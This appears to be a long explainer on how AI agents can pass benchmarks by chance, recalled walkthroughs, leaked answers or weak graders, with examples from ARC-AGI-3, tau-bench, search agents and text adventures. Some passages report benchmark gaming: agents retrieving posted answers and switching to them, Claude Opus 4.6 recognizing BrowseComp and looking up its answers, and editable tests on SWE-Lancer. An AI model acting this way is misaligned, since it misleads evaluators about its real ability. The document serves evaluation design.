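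If the map is complete, it gives the exact chance that a random player wins. A winning state counts as 1 and a lost game as 0. For any other state, the chance is the average of the chances of the states its actions lead to. For example, if one of four keys wins and the other three lose, the chance is 1/4. One step earlier, if one key leads to that state and the other three lose, the chance is 1/16. When routes loop back to earlier states, the program has to solve the equations for all the states together.

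The chance of beating the first level of ls20 by luck is exactly 1 in 355, slightly lower than the chance of guessing four four-option questions in a row (1 in 256). This is about 28 times the limit of 1 in 10,000, which tutorial levels do not have to meet.

Many levels have too many states to map completely, but the designers can still calculate an upper bound on a random player's chance of winning, for example by counting every exit from the mapped area as a win. If a random player wins inside the mapped area once in 50,000 attempts and leaves it once in 20,000, the total chance is at most 1/50,000 + 1/20,000, or about 1 in 14,000, and the level passes.

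Both tests measure only a player who chooses at random and learns nothing, so they are of little use for predicting how other players would do. In the preview version of ls20, the program with a map solved the first two levels in every run, taking no more than 140 actions on the first. A designer who wanted a floor for smart random agents would have to run some, or at least count the combinations of state and action in a level, since the program with a map has to search those.

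The limit also applies to each level separately, and the game confirms each win by moving on to the next level. Suppose a game has five levels after the tutorial, and a random player has exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning each one. If the player could retry each level as often as it liked, it would need about 50,000 attempts on average to win all five, compared with 10^20 if it had to win them all in a row. Whether 50,000 attempts are feasible depends on how many actions the benchmark allows.

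### A random player in a maze

A set of text mazes published in July 2026 shows how strongly a random player's success depends on the number of moves. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) describes small mazes that the agent can't see. The agent moves up, down, left or right and reads messages about what happens, such as hitting a wall. It has to find a key, open a treasure chest and leave through the only exit. Some mazes also have rivers that carry the agent along and pits that move it to another pit.

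In the simplest 3 × 3 mazes, a random player succeeded 4.5% of the time within 35 moves and 24.3% within 70. Across all maze groups, doubling the number of moves made random success about five to eight times as likely. A random player has to find several things in order, and a short attempt often ends before the player finds the first one.

GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, did worse than the random player in every group. In the 3 × 3 mazes with rivers, it solved 2% within 70 moves, compared with 22.3% for random play, possibly because a model can keep repeating a mistake, whereas a random player soon does something else. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Light usually beat random play in the small mazes. In the 5 × 4 mazes, the random player solved 3.2% within 200 moves, and none of the four small models solved more than 3%.

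GPT-5 Mini scored 36% in the 3 × 3 mazes with pits, where random play scored 24.8%. The guessing correction from the first section lowers GPT-5 Mini's score to about 15%, which is weaker evidence that it can keep track of a maze than the raw score might suggest.

Larger models did better. In a few runs on the 5 × 4 mazes, GPT-5.5 solved about 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40%. When Potapov had them write notes before each move, they solved 60% and 70%. The notes contained only what followed from messages the models had already read, but writing them helped the models use that information. Using earlier findings also mattered in ARC-AGI-3.

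### How the score penalizes searching

ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by comparing the agent's number of actions with a human count. Ten members of the public tried each game, without any instructions, and the human count is roughly the median among those who completed the level. If people need h actions and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

S = (h/a)^2.

An agent that needs as many actions as people scores 100%. If it needs twice as many it scores 25%, and if it needs three times as many it scores 11%. In the designers' own example, people complete a level in 10 actions and the agent takes 100. The ratio is 0.1, and squaring it gives a score of 1%. Without the square, the agent would have scored 10%. (An agent can earn a small bonus for beating the human count, but the bonus can't make up for levels it doesn't finish.)

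Only actions in the game count toward the score, so an agent can think for any length of time or run its own programs without affecting it.

Later levels count for more of a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. An agent that completes only the first level, a tutorial, can therefore score at most 6.7% for the game, and less if the game has more levels. This limits what an agent can gain from the level that is easiest to win by luck.

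On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, mainly to save money. An agent that needs 100 actions on a level that takes humans 10 would have to stop at about 50 and would score nothing instead of 1%. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore about 4%.

These rules would eliminate most of what the program with a map achieved. In the preview version of vc33, the program took about 69,000 actions to solve the sixth level. People need about 50 actions for that level in the released game, so if the two versions are alike, an agent now has to stop at 250. Trial and error can still solve short levels. People finish the first level of vc33 in fewer than five actions, and the program needed a median of nine. It would score up to about 20% on that level, but first levels count least.

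The scoring is strict for people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models tested, at 0.5%. The others scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a review of 160 attempts by two slightly later models, describes a common failure in which a model noticed a real effect of an action but built a wrong theory of the game on it. The people who tried 8-10-12 in Wason's puzzle made a similar mistake.

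Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results with two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, while the *Provider Adapter* preserves more of what a model has already worked out.

| Reported (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
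| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize called the September result a major milestone but said it wasn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals while the real world is more open-ended.

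ARC Prize also ran a contest for open-source agents, which had to work offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won with 72.56%, and a $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed, according to Faisal. The games and the scoring had changed since the preview, so that score isn't directly comparable with StochasticGoose's 12.58%.

The methods had also changed by the middle of the year, when the three leading entries all used language models. ARC Prize describes Tufa Labs' mid-year entry, The Duck, as a small model that plays by writing and running Python code. The team found that hand-made tools made it worse. The second-placed entry kept a little of the smart random approach. When it fell back on exploratory clicks, it preferred small, button-like shapes and stopped clicking on kinds of object that never did anything.

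*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The agent tests ideas about a game's rules with short batches of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Unlike StochasticGoose, it has no trained program for deciding where to explore.

### Why the harness made such a difference

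At launch, the designers opposed special harnesses because they wanted to measure what a model could do in an unfamiliar game rather than how cleverly a person had prepared it. They had also seen that such preparation could carry over poorly from one game to another. A harness from Duke University, whose developers had worked with three of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, TR87. On a different game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

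OpenAI objected in July that the simple harness itself handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasons privately before each action. The harness kept the model's past moves and short notes about them but discarded that reasoning, including the plans behind the moves, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens. In a long level, the model would lose the results of its early experiments and might repeat them.

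OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted much of this argument. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings are fair if a company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results with both harnesses and labels each one.

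GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which people often compared, came from different harnesses. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Constantin also notes that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

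But the title of Constantin's article is an overstatement. With retained reasoning and compaction, the features the adapter provides, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the leaderboard games. The same kind of memory helped both models, but the newer one did far better with it.

The adapter doesn't make lucky wins more likely, either. It helps the agent remember what it has tried, but gives it no hints about the game and no credit for wasted actions. A higher score with the adapter therefore shows that a low score with the standard harness can come from forgetting as well as from failing to understand.

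### What a low action count rules out

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which random play can't explain. Suppose a random player has time for five attempts at a level before it reaches the limit of five times the human action count, and each attempt has the highest chance of success the designers allow. Its chance of beating the level would be at most 1 in 2,000. In a game with five levels after the tutorial, its chance of beating all five would be about 1 in 3 × 10^16.

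The result is also strong evidence against smart random search. An agent that searches this way has to try actions to find out which ones are useless, and on the harder preview levels it used thousands. People also use some actions to explore, so an agent that beats the human count on nearly every level can't be trying many things that don't work.

However, an agent can search without acting. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which a model writes its theory of a game as a program, like the Schema agent in the previous section, and plans inside it. The agent can try thousands of moves in its own copy of the game, and none of them count as actions in the real one. Wind's program had the same advantage on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra also wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and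 planned in its own shorthand.

This kind of search works only if the agent's copy of the game is accurate, and the agent has to get the rules right after a few real moves. An agent is still unlikely to do that by luck in dozens of different games.

(The 99% in the title of Zeng and colleagues' work also reflects some second chances. If a game's score was below 80, they ran it again with another model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.)

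An agent could also need few actions because it had practised on very similar games or seen a recording of the solution, so a low action count is not proof that the agent worked out the rules for itself.

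## Can an agent pass by recalling or looking up the answer?

An agent that already has the solution doesn't need to search for it, so a large search space doesn't stop it from passing. A task with 1,000 steps and ten options at each step has 10^1,000 possible sequences, but the working sequence fits on a few pages. Copying it takes longer than copying a ten-step solution but is no harder.

Along with its *ARC-AGI-3* benchmark, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying the moves of people who had solved them. Replay works because a game always responds the same way to the same moves. ARC Prize keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard because it can't ensure that developers haven't used those games in their work.

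Language models recall imperfectly, so a long solution is hard for them to replay from memory unless they can notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose a model recalls each step correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. It would get through ten steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

In the refund task from the first section, an agent could get the solution in four ways:

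- Its training data contained this exact task, so it remembers the password and the order number.
- Its training data contained a *walkthrough*, a step-by-step solution, which explains that the password is in the log.
- It trained on thousands of similar tasks, and the password was usually in a log.
- It finds the solution online during the test.

If the designer changes the password and the order number, memorized answers become useless, but the walkthrough still works. If the designer also moves the password to a backup file, the walkthrough fails too, though an agent trained on enough similar tasks may still look in the backup.

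### Walkthroughs of well-known games

Classic text adventures are a good test of whether a model can recall solutions, because players have published walkthroughs of them for decades. Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, asked ChatGPT for the walkthrough of *Zork*. It could describe the game but not the solution. Its answer put a brass lantern in the mailbox, which actually holds a leaflet.

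They then gave it the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough and asked where particular moves would lead. It was right 62% of the time about moves in the walkthrough but only 19% of the time about the same paths in reverse, so a player can have the solution without having learned the map.

Models still did badly at *Zork* three years later. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) tested chatbots from three companies, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of 350 points. It wrote that the game's maze "has a specific solution", but then proposed dropping objects to mark its path. Gerrits couldn't rule out that the models had been trained on walkthroughs, but took the low scores as a sign of little or no contamination (test material in the training data).

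A low score is weak evidence that an agent hasn't memorized the answer, because a model can recall what to do and still not do it. *FlashAdventure* asked two models about specific situations in its adventure games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no prior knowledge, while GPT-4o showed contamination and invented details on three of ten questions. In one case, GPT-4o recalled something specific about a game but didn't take the corresponding action when it played.

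Newer models are better at using what they remember. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary for its first turn in *Zork* includes the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough." With 500 commands it averaged 85.7% of the points, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100%. Cui and colleagues think GPT-6 Astra's main advantage is that it can recover. Earlier models started a remembered sequence but got stuck in loops after dying or meeting something unexpected, whereas GPT-6 Astra returns to the sequence and finishes it. Its *Zork* score is therefore good evidence that it can carry out and repair a long plan, but not that it can discover one.

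Agents don't solve every well-documented game from memory. GPT-6 Astra never reached the maximum score in 29 of the 54 Jericho games, although following a walkthrough would have reached it within 500 commands in 21 of those 29. In the game based on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, it averaged 39.5%.

The model can also solve puzzles by inference. Cui and colleagues had it play *Break-In*, a less documented game, with the built-in hints turned off. In the game, a cockerel guards a chicken coop, and the player can find a red hat. At command 177, the model's reasoning linked the hat to the cockerel's red comb. It put on the hat 40 commands later, and the cockerel let it into the coop. A player following a walkthrough would not have needed to work out why the hat mattered.

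### The same agent in a familiar and an unfamiliar game

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) compares classic Pokémon games with fan-made versions that have new regions and rules. When asked how to progress, leading models could supply nearly all the steps for *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Crystal*, but under 30% for the fan-made *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*. In *Red*, for example, thirsty guards let the player into a city in exchange for a drink from a vending machine elsewhere. A new player has to discover this by exploring, but GPT-5 could recall it.

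The researchers then ran one agent, based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, on both kinds of game. On the first screen of *Red*, it planned to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by walking out of town, which it could not have learned from the screen. Within 100 rounds it had a Pokémon, had won a battle and had reached the next city. In *Brown*, the player gets a first Pokémon by walking to the neighbouring town, but the agent spent its first 100 rounds visiting houses in the starting town, then got stuck in a loop.

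Two pairs of games are a small sample, and the fan-made games may also be harder at the start. But the agent's plan on the first screen shows directly that it was using remembered information, which scores alone could not establish.

### Checking whether memory explains the scores

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) looked for memorization in *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game whose dialogue fans have posted online. Models that reproduced the fan transcripts more closely tended to score higher. When the researchers masked the names, reworded the text and required the models to reason, this link disappeared, and the models' ranking matched the judged quality of their reasoning. Because the researchers made all three changes at once, the result doesn't show which one mattered.

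In one test, models had to put shuffled images from the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* in order. A few did moderately well, but the results didn't correlate with scores in the game. Memory of the level therefore probably didn't determine the models' ranking in the game.

They didn't run such checks on *Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* or *Sokoban*, because they considered overlap with training data "negligible" in games with so many possible positions. That makes sense for *Tetris*, where the pieces arrive in a different order each time. But a level of *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes, always starts in the same position. If a benchmark uses published levels, their solutions may be in a model's training data, even if the boxes could take a huge number of positions.

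### Training on lookalike tasks

A model can also benefit from its training without having seen a test task or its solution. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 used hidden puzzles for official scores, and each puzzle had its own rule, so memorizing public answers was no use. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this protection no longer works if the hidden puzzles are similar in kind to the public ones. A developer can proceed as follows:

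1. Ask a model to write new puzzles of the same type.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat this until the model has trained on millions of puzzles.

The ARC team calls the result a *dense sampling* of the task space. Almost any hidden puzzle then resembles something from training, so the model has little left to work out during the test.

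A developer can feasibly train a model on nearly every kind of rule. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, all equally common. A training set of 10,000 random puzzles would include about 63% of them. With 100,000 puzzles, the chance that any given kind is missing falls to about 1 in 22,000. The enormous number of possible answer grids makes no difference, because the developer only has to cover the kinds of rule.

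The team believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles are grids of digits, and each digit is displayed to people as a colour. The prompt contained neither the benchmark's name nor the colour code, yet the model's reasoning included the correct colours, "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

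The digit 3 has no natural link to green, and even a model that knew the ten colours would have only a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits to their colours by guessing. Gemini 3 was therefore almost certainly trained on ARC material and could recognize it from the format alone.

This is much weaker evidence of dense sampling. The first ARC puzzles came out in 2019, and a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages about them. The code doesn't show that Google generated lookalike puzzles, that the model had seen any hidden ones, or that familiarity raised its score. A more direct test would compare the model's scores on new puzzles of the familiar kind with its scores on a different kind that people find equally hard.

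### Answers found during the test

Agents with web access can find a benchmark's answers during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the exam with answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent compared its answer with the posted one and switched.

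When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. So few questions were affected that this changes the overall score by at most half a point. They warn that small leaks can decide close rankings, but this leak alone could not close the 2.2-point gap between two models that they give as an example. In their tests, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages.

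Leaks can be much more common on older exams. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. They used a language model to detect when a retrieved page gave away the answer. The table compares how often that happened with how much the agent gained from searching.

| Questions | Answer retrieved | Score without search | Score with search |
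|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Once the agent had an answer in front of it, it usually used it. On MedQA, its provisional answer was right 8% of the time just before such a discovery and 90% of the time just after. (The 8% is a little harsh, because the researchers counted having no answer yet as a wrong one.)

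But leaked answers explain only part of the agent's gain from searching. On MedXpertQA, its score rose by 12 points, although it retrieved the answer to only 1% of the questions. On MedMCQA, it scored about 85% on the questions whose answers it didn't retrieve. Wang and colleagues estimate that the score on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam was inflated by up to 4%, but by their own count the agent found answers to only three of those 149 questions, which could raise the score by two points at most.

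Frequent leaks can leave the score almost unchanged. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes recognized that it was taking BrowseComp and looked up the benchmark's answers instead of researching the questions.

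Other agents search the web without finding any solutions. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that looks up background information before writing programs that simulate an environment. The paper reports that, on three benchmarks, no run of ten words or symbols appeared in both the retrieved pages and the correct program. This makes direct copying unlikely, but an agent could borrow a program's structure and rename its parts without leaving such a match.

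### Keeping the answers out of reach

A private test set is the most direct defence against memorized answers and published walkthroughs. ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games hidden. It uses 55 of them to test models that companies run on their own servers. The games have to pass through those servers, which *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges creates a small risk of leaks. The other 55 are for the contest, where agents run offline. These games are less likely to leak, but a company that won't hand over its model can't take part. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the tasks.

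If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, an agent can still pass by training on similar tasks. ARC Prize therefore gave the hidden games mostly different rules from the public ones. To check that any two games differed, the designers looked for a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

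However, they can only compare games they know about, and nobody outside a company knows everything its model has trained on. A developer could also generate games with a wide enough variety of rules to cover many of the hidden ones. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from such preparation, but only promises to do so "to the extent possible".

Freshly generated tasks can't have been in the training data. A program like the one behind ACE-Bench can produce new timetables indefinitely, so remembering old answers doesn't help. But a model can train on thousands of timetables from the same program and learn how they work, and protecting against that requires new kinds of task.

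New games take more effort to make, and they don't stay new. Cui and colleagues point out that even an obscure game can enter the next round of training data once someone publishes transcripts of it. They suggest creating games for each evaluation, where one model writes the game and another plays it, with a person in between. Scores from different rounds would then be hard to compare unless the designers could show that the games were equally difficult.

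Designers can block a search agent's access to sources of answers, but blocking one website leaves the copies on others. Han and colleagues also excluded pages published after a benchmark's release, which lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam further. Some of that drop may come from losing useful new information rather than leaked answers.

Date filters are also unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues) tested them on forecasting questions about events that had already happened, where the agent should see only pages from before the event. For 41% of the questions, Google's filter let through a page that revealed the answer, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%.

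A stricter option is to let agents search only a fixed collection of documents, but a collection that is safe for one benchmark can contain the answers to another. One commercial agent, Valyu, appears to search restricted sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. It retrieved no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in that database, Wang and colleagues found leaks for 78%. Restricting search also doesn't stop a model from answering from memory, as MiniMax M2.5 could for many BrowseComp-Plus questions.

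Researchers can also check for leaks afterwards if they have the full trajectories. On one set of questions, Wang and colleagues' automatic detector caught 83% of the leaks that people had identified, with no false alarms. This check is much harder with commercial agents, which often provide only a summary and a list of pages.

### When prior knowledge is a fair way to pass

Using learned knowledge is often a real ability. A doctor who recognizes a disease from memory isn't cheating, and neither is an engineer who checks the log first because passwords often end up there.

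This defence holds when the knowledge would also help with new cases of the work the score is supposed to predict. For example, knowing that two drugs interact helps with the next patient in a way that knowing the answer to question 212 is C does not. In the refund task, the habit of checking logs would be useful in other shops, but a memorized password would work only in this one.

Whether the defence holds also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. GPT-5's knowledge of the thirsty guards is useful for finishing *Pokémon Red*, but it spoils a test of how well an agent explores an unknown world. Similarly, a model trained on a million lookalike puzzles may be very good at them, but its high score wouldn't show what ARC Prize wants to know, which is how a system handles problems that nobody designed or trained it for.

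Users often want a search agent to find an answer that someone has already published. Han and colleagues recommend testing these agents on benchmarks built for finding information, such as BrowseComp, rather than on general exams. A copied exam answer shows little about how the agent would handle a question that nobody has answered online.

Looking up the answer is harder to judge in PubMedQA, because the paper behind a question contains both the answer and the best evidence. A good researcher would also look for that paper, so finding it is a fair way to pass a test of finding medical research, but not a test of interpreting it.

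## Can an agent pass because the grader is weak?

The chance of passing by a blind guess depends on how many answers the grader accepts. Suppose the right answer to a task is a six-digit code. If the grader accepts only that code, a blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. But if it accepts any reply that contains the code, an agent can pass every time by printing all million codes.

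A multiple-choice test is easy to grade, because a program only has to compare two letters. When an agent writes its own answer, repairs a program or changes a database, the grader has to interpret the result. Free-form tasks therefore prevent guessing only if the grader can tell good work from bad. Most agent benchmarks use one or more of these four kinds of grader:

| Grader | What it may wrongly accept | How designers can check it |
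|---|---|---|
| String matching | A reply that lists many answers, or contains the right text by chance | Run an agent that prints everything it can find |
| State comparison | Doing nothing when nothing should change, or damage in places the grader ignores | Run an agent that does nothing, and compare the whole environment |
| Tests of a program | A program that fails only in cases nobody tested | Write more tests and run them on programs that passed |
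| Model judge | Wrong, vague or empty answers | Compare its verdicts with people's, including on bad answers |

A weak grader helps weak agents most. If an agent really completes a share p of the tasks, and the grader passes a share f of its failures, the score is

s = p + (1 − p) × f.

This is the guessing formula from the first section, with f in place of the success rate of a guess. At f = 10%, an agent that completes 20% of the tasks scores 28%, while one that completes 90% scores 91%. But f depends on the agent as well as the grader, because agents fail in different ways and some kinds of failure pass much more often than others.

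### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues' checklist sets two conditions for trusting a pass. *Task validity* means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task.

In the refund task, task validity fails if the customer quotes her order number and the refund tool works without the database, because the agent can then issue the refund without finding the password. Outcome validity fails if the grader accepts a refund of any order, not just hers.

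The checklist has 43 items, including a third group on how designers report their results. Besides asking for answers that are too complex to guess, it has other items that concern guessing:

- An agent shouldn't get credit for listing every possible answer.
- The correct final state should be complex enough that a random or trivial change is unlikely to produce it.
- Designers should report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

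Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Only GAIA had published a score for anything that could count as a trivial agent, in this case a search engine.

A benchmark falls short if it misses a single item, so the counts make the problems look worse than they are. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, is among the seven with task validity problems only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python. Other flaws could invalidate a score. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, left its tests where an agent could change them, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Cybench, a set of security exercises, was the only benchmark that met every item for both kinds of validity.

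### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents that have to follow a company's written policy. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse, which leaves the database as it was.

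An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, which is how the empty-response agent from the first section passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 out of 50). It passed 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues compare the 38% with 35% for a GPT-4o agent. In the results posted with *τ-bench*, three differently built GPT-4o agents scored 32.5%, 36.5% and 42.0%, so the do-nothing agent beat two of them.

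Requiring repeated success works well against lucky guesses, but it favors an agent that passes because the grader is weak. The best of the three GPT-4o agents passed 42% of the airline tasks on one attempt, but only 20% when it had to pass all four attempts. The do-nothing agent scores 38% however many times it repeats the tasks, because its passes don't depend on luck.

Some newer models also scored below 38%, the score an agent gets by doing nothing. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran many models on the same 50 tasks with one general-purpose harness, GPT-5 scored 30% and DeepSeek R1 scored 10%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, passing 27 tasks. Doing nothing passes only 19, so at least eight of those 27 must have required a change to the database or particular text in the reply. GPT-5 passed 15 tasks, and judging from its score alone, all of them could have been tasks that an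 agent passes by doing nothing.

The guessing correction doesn't help with this problem. It would turn GPT-5's score of 30% into −13%, because the formula assumes that an agent falls back on the trivial strategy whenever it can't solve a task. Models trained to be helpful tend to take some action instead. Two separate scores would be more informative, one for the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing and one for the rest.

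A designer could also pair tasks and give the agent credit only if it handles both correctly. For example, one customer might ask for a refund that the policy allows, and another for one that it forbids. An agent that always refuses or always grants refunds would then score zero.

Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity, but their detailed assessment lists the flaw under outcome validity. Either label fits, depending on what counts as completing the task. If the correct final database state is enough, the agent completed the task without being able to apply the policy. If the customer also has to get an answer, the agent passed without completing the task.

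### What later versions of τ-bench changed

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since released τ²-bench, which fixed some of the code and added telecom tasks, and then τ³-bench. Sierra says the benchmark's users largely drove the task revisions in τ³-bench. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. The fixes Cao examined edited the customer's instructions or the expected actions but did not change the airline's policy.

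Other researchers made their own corrected versions of τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) introduced τ-Bench Verified, which corrects wrong answers and clarifies contradictory policies. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops 24 of the 50 airline tasks, mostly because the answer key was wrong or the task was unclear.

These repairs mainly help agents that did good work but failed anyway. That may be because auditors tend to start with failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), for example, gave two models the transcripts of failed airline runs and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. A check limited to failed runs can't find undeserved passes. Correcting the answer key also doesn't stop the do-nothing agent from passing if the right outcome is still an unchanged database. In that case, the grader has to check something else, such as whether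 the agent looked up the booking or gave the customer the right reason.

### An agent that lists everything

When a τ-bench task requires specific text in the reply, the grader checks only whether that text appears anywhere in the reply. An agent that prints everything in the database therefore passes a few tasks that an agent that does nothing fails. The printing agent scored 40% on the airline tasks, one task more than the agent that does nothing, and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

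This kind of matching is especially weak when the answer is short. In one τ-bench task the required text is "4". A reply that quotes a random six-digit order number contains a 4 about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9^6). An agent can therefore pass without trying to cheat, and a long, confused reply has a better chance of passing than a short wrong one. A grader that ignores negation would also accept "the answer is not 4".

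WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, has the same weakness, because a reply can pass when it contains extra text alongside the correct answer. Requiring the whole answer to match exactly stops an agent from listing possibilities, but designers then have to allow for every reasonable way of writing the answer.

### Comparing the environment before and after

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built a stricter kind of state comparison for office software. Their 224 tasks run on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and the grading has three steps:

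1. A program copies every table of the service's database before the agent starts and again when it finishes.
2. It compares the copies and lists each record that the agent added, deleted or changed.
3. It checks this list against rules for the task. A rule can specify the type of change, the table, the contents of certain fields and the number of records, and other rules forbid side effects.

In one Agent-Diff task, the user's files include two copies of a text about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent has to delete the copy in the wrong folder, read the other one, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. A grader that only checked for the tag would pass an agent that left the misfiled copy in place or deleted ten unrelated files. Agent-Diff can catch both mistakes. Because the tasks ask for changes, an agent that does nothing should also fail.

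A grader that compares only final states can't detect whether the agent read a file, because reading changes nothing. Suppose the task is to tag texts that mention Argentina. A text about Argentina's economic crisis will almost certainly mention it, so an agent can guess that the tag is needed and pass without reading the file. To prevent this, a designer could make the tag depend on something unpredictable in the file, or check the agent's trajectory as well as the final state.

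Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state and would miss unrelated changes, but Zhu and colleagues found that it checks both the relevant and irrelevant parts of the database. Zhu and colleagues' account fits better with *SENTINEL* (2026), which describes the grader for a later set of banking tasks in the same family. That grader carries out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's, field by field. OSWorld, a test of general computer use, is a better example of the weakness Pysklo and colleagues describe. Its grader checks only the parts of the computer that matter for the task, so an agent can do damage elsewhere and still pass.

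### Tests that miss mistakes

Programming benchmarks usually grade an agent's program by running tests on it. Tests can't cover every input, so a wrong program passes if it happens to work on the inputs tested.

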